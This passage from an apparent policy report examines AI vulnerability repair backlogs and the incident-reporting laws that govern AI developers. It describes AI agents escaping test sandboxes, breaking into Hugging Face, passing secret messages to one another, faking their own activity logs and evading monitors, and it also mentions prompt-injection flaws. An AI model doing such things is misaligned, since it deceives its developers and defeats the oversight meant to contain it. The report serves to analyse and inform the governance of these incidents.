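| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that were patched doubled, but the number left unpatched almost tripled, so the data can be used to argue for or against the claim that repair is improving.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number reported to maintainers but not marked fixed at 4,866. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why VulnCheck's count is lower than 629. VulnCheck used the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", whereas the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether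 or not they replied to Anthropic.

The choice of count matters most for the recent trend. VulnCheck says Anthropic recorded 15 more fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's own count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, but even at that rate, about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to work through the backlog of 4,458 reports.

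Maintainers won't have to fix all of those, because some aren't real flaws. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, in many cases because they had asked for every report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have assessed 25 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. About three in four were false alarms, the same proportion as in the invented example of automated review.

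Ranking findings by risk doesn't work well if the severity ratings are inflated. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A team that relied on Claude's ratings would therefore put nearly every finding at the top of its list.

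### What automated review can take over

These problems come more from checking and repairing flaws than from finding them, which AI now does much better. On one academic test, language models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 Anthropic findings they reviewed. But by October Anthropic had 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it described itself as "bottlenecked" on people.

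Maintainers seem much more likely to fix a finding if it was checked before it was sent. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, of which maintainers have fixed 80%. It checks each finding and attaches evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. Its 80% fix rate is far higher than 12%, but this is only suggestive because the search covers few projects and KIberblick is describing its own work.

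Machine-checked proofs could reduce the need for human reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs that made the property false before it could prove it. An ordinary program checks every step of such a proof, so reviewers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning or sort through false alarms. Proofs like these used to take a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

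A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One of the 123 proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Code reviewers would no longer have to look for that category of flaw, but the proof wouldn't reveal that the account managers' assistant has too much access. A firm could try to prove that the code connecting the assistant to the database only ever returns the record of the customer who wrote in, but a person would still have to decide whether that was the right rule.

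AI helps most with code review and testing, and least with the threat model, the permissions check and sign-off. Those last three steps depend on knowing what the business wants and which losses it can accept. In the worst cases of 2026, most of the missing controls belonged to those steps. For example, a code scanner would not have detected that OpenAI's monitor was off or that an Amazon engineer's role was too broad.

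### Which firms are falling behind

The gap between delivery and review is probably widening for most firms that deploy agents. The evidence is indirect, since nobody seems to have published figures on how long agents wait for review or how much time reviewers spend on each one. The repair figures clearly suggest that the gap is widening, and the figures on code volume also suggest this, but the World Economic Forum's figures suggest that it is narrowing for firms that had no process a year earlier.

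Large software vendors are in the best position to keep up, because they own their code and can pay people to fix it. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its partners' success, and more patches don't show that a backlog is shrinking if the company is also finding more flaws. But these vendors' repairs don't appear in Anthropic's ledger, so it makes overall progress on fixing flaws look worse than it is.

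Security review is most likely to be falling behind at firms that raised output without adding reviewers, such as an employer that requires AI use but keeps its security budget flat, or a start-up whose only security engineer also builds the product. Amazon responded to its March outages by adding approvals for its critical retail systems. A bank that runs two agents and takes a month to approve a third may be keeping up, but it uses less AI as a result.

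Open-source projects are worse off than any of these, because many depend on volunteers and can't raise their budgets to match the number of reports. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, partly so that more people can help with them. The Center for Internet Security says some programmes that reward outside researchers have had to close because they received too many reports.

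Companies that deploy agents inherit some of that backlog. Many connect their agents to other systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but many of those reported privately were still unfixed in late November. A firm that reviewed its own assistant thoroughly could still have connected it to the customer database through software with one of these flaws.

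## Whether incident reporting would reveal a shortfall

Customers usually learn that a firm's security is weak after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody tells them. If incidents reliably became public, a firm that neglected security would build a record that customers, insurers and regulators could use against it. But most of what the public knows about AI agent failures in 2026 came from reporters, victims and companies that chose to disclose them.

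### What the tens of thousands of incidents were

In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the companies' most advanced models. The total covers any successful or failed attempt by a model to do something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as get around guardrails, escape an isolated test environment, hijack a website or avoid a monitor. Some of the incidents happened in tests where the company was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

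Mills's anonymous sources knew of no real-world harm from most of these incidents so far, but they gave no number for the serious ones. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the most severe OpenAI had seen, and that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's pause in training. Neither statement confirms or disputes the total. Mills also cites Anthropic's published finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests with tasks the model could not solve any other way.

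Rates like that make a large total unsurprising. A company that runs a million tests and sees misbehaviour in 2% of them has 20,000 incidents, even if none of them touched anything outside the test. Narrower definitions give far smaller numbers:

| What somebody counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Problematic steps by advanced models, in tests and in real use (Mills's sources) | Tens of thousands |
| Escapes from testing environments by OpenAI's agents (California's lawsuit) | At least 80 |
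| Cases of unauthorised access to real organisations by Anthropic's models in hacking tests (Anthropic's own review) | 4 |

The total of tens of thousands depends on how many tests vendors run and how broadly the sources define an incident, so it is poor evidence that vendors under-invest in security. It is better evidence that outsiders see only a small part of what the companies know, since Mills's sources said many of the incidents were not yet public.

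When KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might also have had incidents to disclose. Meta later announced incidents of its own.

### Who has to report what

Several laws now require some companies to report some incidents. This is how the main ones stood in December 2026:

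| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | To whom, and how fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Developers of the largest AI models | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | State Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | A similar list | The state, 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
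| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental-rights law | National regulators, 2 to 15 days | The EU has moved to delay most high-risk rules until at least December 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office; under the code, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
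| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency; warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Reporting duty since 11 September 2026 |
| US securities rule | Listed companies | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Public filing, four business days after the company decides the incident is material | In force since December 2023 |

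Only the securities rule automatically produces a public document. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn affected users, but their reports to the authorities are confidential. New York's reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

California's incident reports are exempt too. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state may share them with the governor and the legislature, but that those copies may leave out anything a company calls a trade secret. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

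The American AI laws also leave out most of the firms that use agents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes incident reporting as common to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which govern the most powerful models. California and New York place the duty to report on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A retailer whose agent leaks customer records doesn't have to report the leak to either state under these laws, though it may have to under an ordinary data breach law.

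### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The break-in does not fit the first three, which are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a loss of control that causes death or injury.

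The fourth comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's findings, OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer.

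KQED says the law's exemption for evaluations excluded the break-in. That reading may be wrong, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and hacking a test target is different from deceiving OpenAI. The requirement of catastrophic risk is probably the bigger obstacle. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An official could reasonably decide that a break-in at one software company did not show a materially higher risk of that. Either way, other developers now know how the state interprets the law.

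A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is defensible for a law about catastrophes, but it means we can learn almost nothing about everyday security from a lack of reports under SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the break-in, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

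In September, Governor Newsom also ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. They were still proposals in early December.

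### Three hypothetical events

Consider how the rules would apply to three events much more ordinary than a catastrophe.

In the first case, the account managers' assistant posts 50,000 customer records to a chat channel that every employee can read. A manager deletes the post the next morning, and no outsider sees it. In the second, a vendor's agent escapes a hacking test and copies files from another company. In the third, a researcher tells a vendor that a hostile email can make its agent forward a user's messages, and nobody has yet exploited the flaw.

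| Rule | Leak inside the firm | Test agent enters another company | Unexploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No report | Probably no report | No report |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | No report, since the assistant isn't high-risk | Probably no report | No report |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Probably no report | Probably a report by the vendor | No report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | A report by the victim if the break-in endangers its products | No report |
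| US securities rule | Only if listed and the leak is material | Only if listed and the incident is material | No report |
| EU data protection law | Often a report | A report by the victim if the files hold personal data | No report |

The most relevant law for the leak inside the firm is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is not specific to AI. It requires a firm to report a personal data breach to a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting this duty to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. California's data breach law exempts an employee's good-faith access to data for the employer's purposes, so a firm with only Californian customers might not have to notify anyone. Meta's exposure in March was roughly this kind of leak, and it became public because The Information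 saw an internal incident report.

A vendor would probably have to report only one of the three, the test agent's break-in, and only in Europe. The EU's code of practice covers serious incidents throughout a model's life and lists cyberattacks among them, though it is somewhat unclear how the code applies to unreleased models. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Meta has refused, but it still has a general duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay.

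Outside that code, the reporting duties fall mainly on the company that the agent entered. That company can report only what it notices, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not know this had happened until Anthropic told them.

Nobody has to report the unexploited flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines apply when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw. Yet leaving a serious report unread for six months is neglect that a vendor's customers would want to know about. None of the three events would automatically lead to a public notice unless a listed company judged it material.

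### Why firms report less than they know

The company involved usually decides first whether an event is reportable. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess a possible incident, rate its severity, investigate it, and then analyse whether any law requires a report. This arrangement is normal, and regulators could hardly do the first assessment themselves, but it means that a company makes the decision at the time it has most to lose from a report.

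Suppose reporting an incident would cost a firm $2 million in legal fees and lost business. If the firm stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, it will lose $5 million and pay a $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows for a violation. At a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs an average of $600,000. Reporting is cheaper only when the chance of exposure exceeds one in three. Below that, firms have a financial incentive to stay silent, though many will report anyway because they or their lawyers take the law seriously.

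Disclosing an incident carries legal risk. California sued OpenAI after the company published a detailed account of its worst incident, and other companies have probably noticed. A firm's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible about the causes of an incident, because a candid analysis could become evidence in a lawsuit. A vendor also loses standing with customers when it admits a failure that its competitors have kept quiet about.

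Vague definitions make it easier not to report incidents. Staff who see an agent open the wrong record can call it a bug, a near miss or an incident, and only one of those labels may lead to a report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common reporting format for AI incidents in 2025, but governments and companies have no shared definition.

Poor records would also limit incident reporting, because firms can't report incidents they never saw, and many can't audit everything their agents do. Even the records a firm has can be false, since OpenAI's agents faked some of theirs.

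SB 53's 15-day deadline begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never reads its test logs will not trigger it. No one read the records of Anthropic's earliest break-in for three months, and even a much broader reporting law would not have required a report during that time.

Better detection can also make a careful firm look worse. For example, a careful firm might have 20 incidents in a year and notice 90% of them, while a careless one has 60 and notices 20%. If both report everything they notice, the careful firm reports 18 and the careless one 12. A customer who compared the two numbers would choose the careless firm.

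Checks on compliance are weak too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, explains that SB 53 trusts companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence because they hold most of the expertise, and that government bodies can then verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify those claims, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

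ARI is campaigning for stricter rules, but events have largely supported its objection. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, as Mission Local reports.

### What vendors do with researchers' reports

Outside researchers find many flaws before attackers do. Their reports could show how seriously a vendor takes security, but the vendor usually controls whether the public hears about them. Researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it, often about 90 days, before publishing. Many reward programmes forbid publication without the vendor's consent.

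A report about ChatGPT went unanswered until Patrick Wardle wrote to people at OpenAI directly, and the public knows this because Wardle said so. A researcher without contacts at the company might have given up, and one who wanted the reward might have kept quiet about the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both objected to the methods of researchers who broke into their systems, though OpenAI later apologised. Vendors are entitled to set limits, because an uninvited intruder can do damage, but fewer researchers will report what they find if they expect a dispute.

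Some vendors fix flaws without announcing them. In August 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, described a flaw that let Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw but told Korman that it would not notify customers. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published a notice about EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in the same assistant, even though it had already fixed that flaw and knew of no affected customers.

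There is a persuasive case for fixing many flaws in a hosted service silently, because the repair reaches every customer at once and they have nothing to install. That case fails for the audit log flaw, because customers who had relied on their logs needed to know that some entries might be missing. Silent fixes also hide how long a flaw lasted and how many similar ones the vendor has repaired, which a buyer would need to know to judge the vendor's investment in security.

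From December 2027, Europe's Cyber Resilience Act will limit the practice by requiring manufacturers to publish information about the flaws they have fixed, though they may delay publication when it would do more harm than good. The act will apply to vendors of downloadable coding agents, but it generally doesn't cover agents that customers use only through a website, so many agents may be exempt.

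### Databases that depend on the news

Two public collections are meant to record what goes wrong with AI more generally. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. The database's editors look for a published account of each event, usually a news story, and group accounts of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news automatically and uses a language model to classify what it finds. It separates incidents, in which AI caused harm, from hazards, in which AI plausibly could have.

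These collections are useful for finding examples and spotting new kinds of failure. They can also keep embarrassing incidents on record, though their contents depend on what the press covers. The press will report a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but probably not an agent that had access to too many records for a year.

Changes in the number of entries are also hard to interpret. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 incidents in one year and reporters hear of 1% of them, which gives the databases 10 entries. The next year, firms improve their security and incidents fall to 800, but reporters have become more interested and hear of 3%. The rise from 10 entries to 24 would suggest that security was getting much worse, even though incidents had fallen by a fifth.

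The surge of stories since July has probably had some of this effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, reporters looked for similar cases and found them. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Subpoenas and investigations

Governments can demand information that companies don't volunteer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

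California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and by 18 November the state had sued OpenAI. Mission Local reports that members of Congress also demanded key records from the company, with little success.

An investigator can subpoena evidence that no incident report contains, such as the emails in which OpenAI's employees warned executives about monitoring, and any security requests that executives refused. The independent researchers who examined the break-in, from METR and Redwood Research, agreed at OpenAI's request not to look into how effective the company's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

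Investigations are a poor way to monitor a whole industry, though. They usually begin after harm or publicity, so they concentrate on companies that already have a bad reputation or have been open about their failures. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and a company that settles early may never have to publish its internal documents. The thousands of firms that deploy agents are unlikely ever to be subpoenaed about them.

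### How much firms should have to report

The case against requiring companies to report everything is serious. If California had received 30,000 reports of the kind Mills describes, and each took two hours to assess, the work would have taken about 33 full-time employees a year. Most of them would have spent it reading about failed attempts to escape from tests, and the few reports that mattered might have gone unread for weeks.

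Reporting also takes time away from repair, since the people who write the first notice are often the ones trying to stop the incident. A broad reporting duty could even discourage testing. If a company had to file a report with the state every time a model misbehaved in a safety test, it could reduce its paperwork by running fewer tests.

Early public disclosure can help attackers too. In 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the US securities regulator that one of its victims had failed to disclose the attack, apparently to increase the pressure to pay. American banking groups later asked the regulator to drop its disclosure rule. Disclosure is particularly hard to time for prompt injection. Researchers normally publish once a vendor has fixed a flaw, but if nobody can fully fix prompt injection, a detailed account may stay useful to attackers for a long time.

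These objections mostly apply to public or indiscriminate reporting. Aviation has dealt with similar problems since 1976 through a confidential system that NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes information others can learn from. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. A separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

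A similar system for AI could have been useful in May, when one team at OpenAI saw agents passing messages through an unauthorised channel. A member of that team could have described it to a neutral body, which could have warned other developers, without naming OpenAI, to check their own tests. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, mainly those who raise catastrophic risks or violations of the act. An employee who had seen only odd messages would have had little reason to think the law protected them.

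The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but so few companies train the largest models that insiders could often guess which company a report described. California's yearly summary will have this problem even if it leaves out names. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because the next mistake could kill them, whereas an engineer whose company leaks customer records faces no such danger.

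NASA warns that its voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. A confidential system could reveal that many firms give their agents too much access, but it would hide which firms had refused to pay for better security.

To show under-investment, an incident report would have to describe the company's security decisions as well as the incident. SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the form to include which control was missing, what it would have cost, or whether anyone had asked for it. There is also no standard to compare the answers with, since the act leaves companies to explain what a California Assembly analysis calls "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's voluntary account in August, in which the company admitted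 that its monitor had been off, revealed more than the form would.
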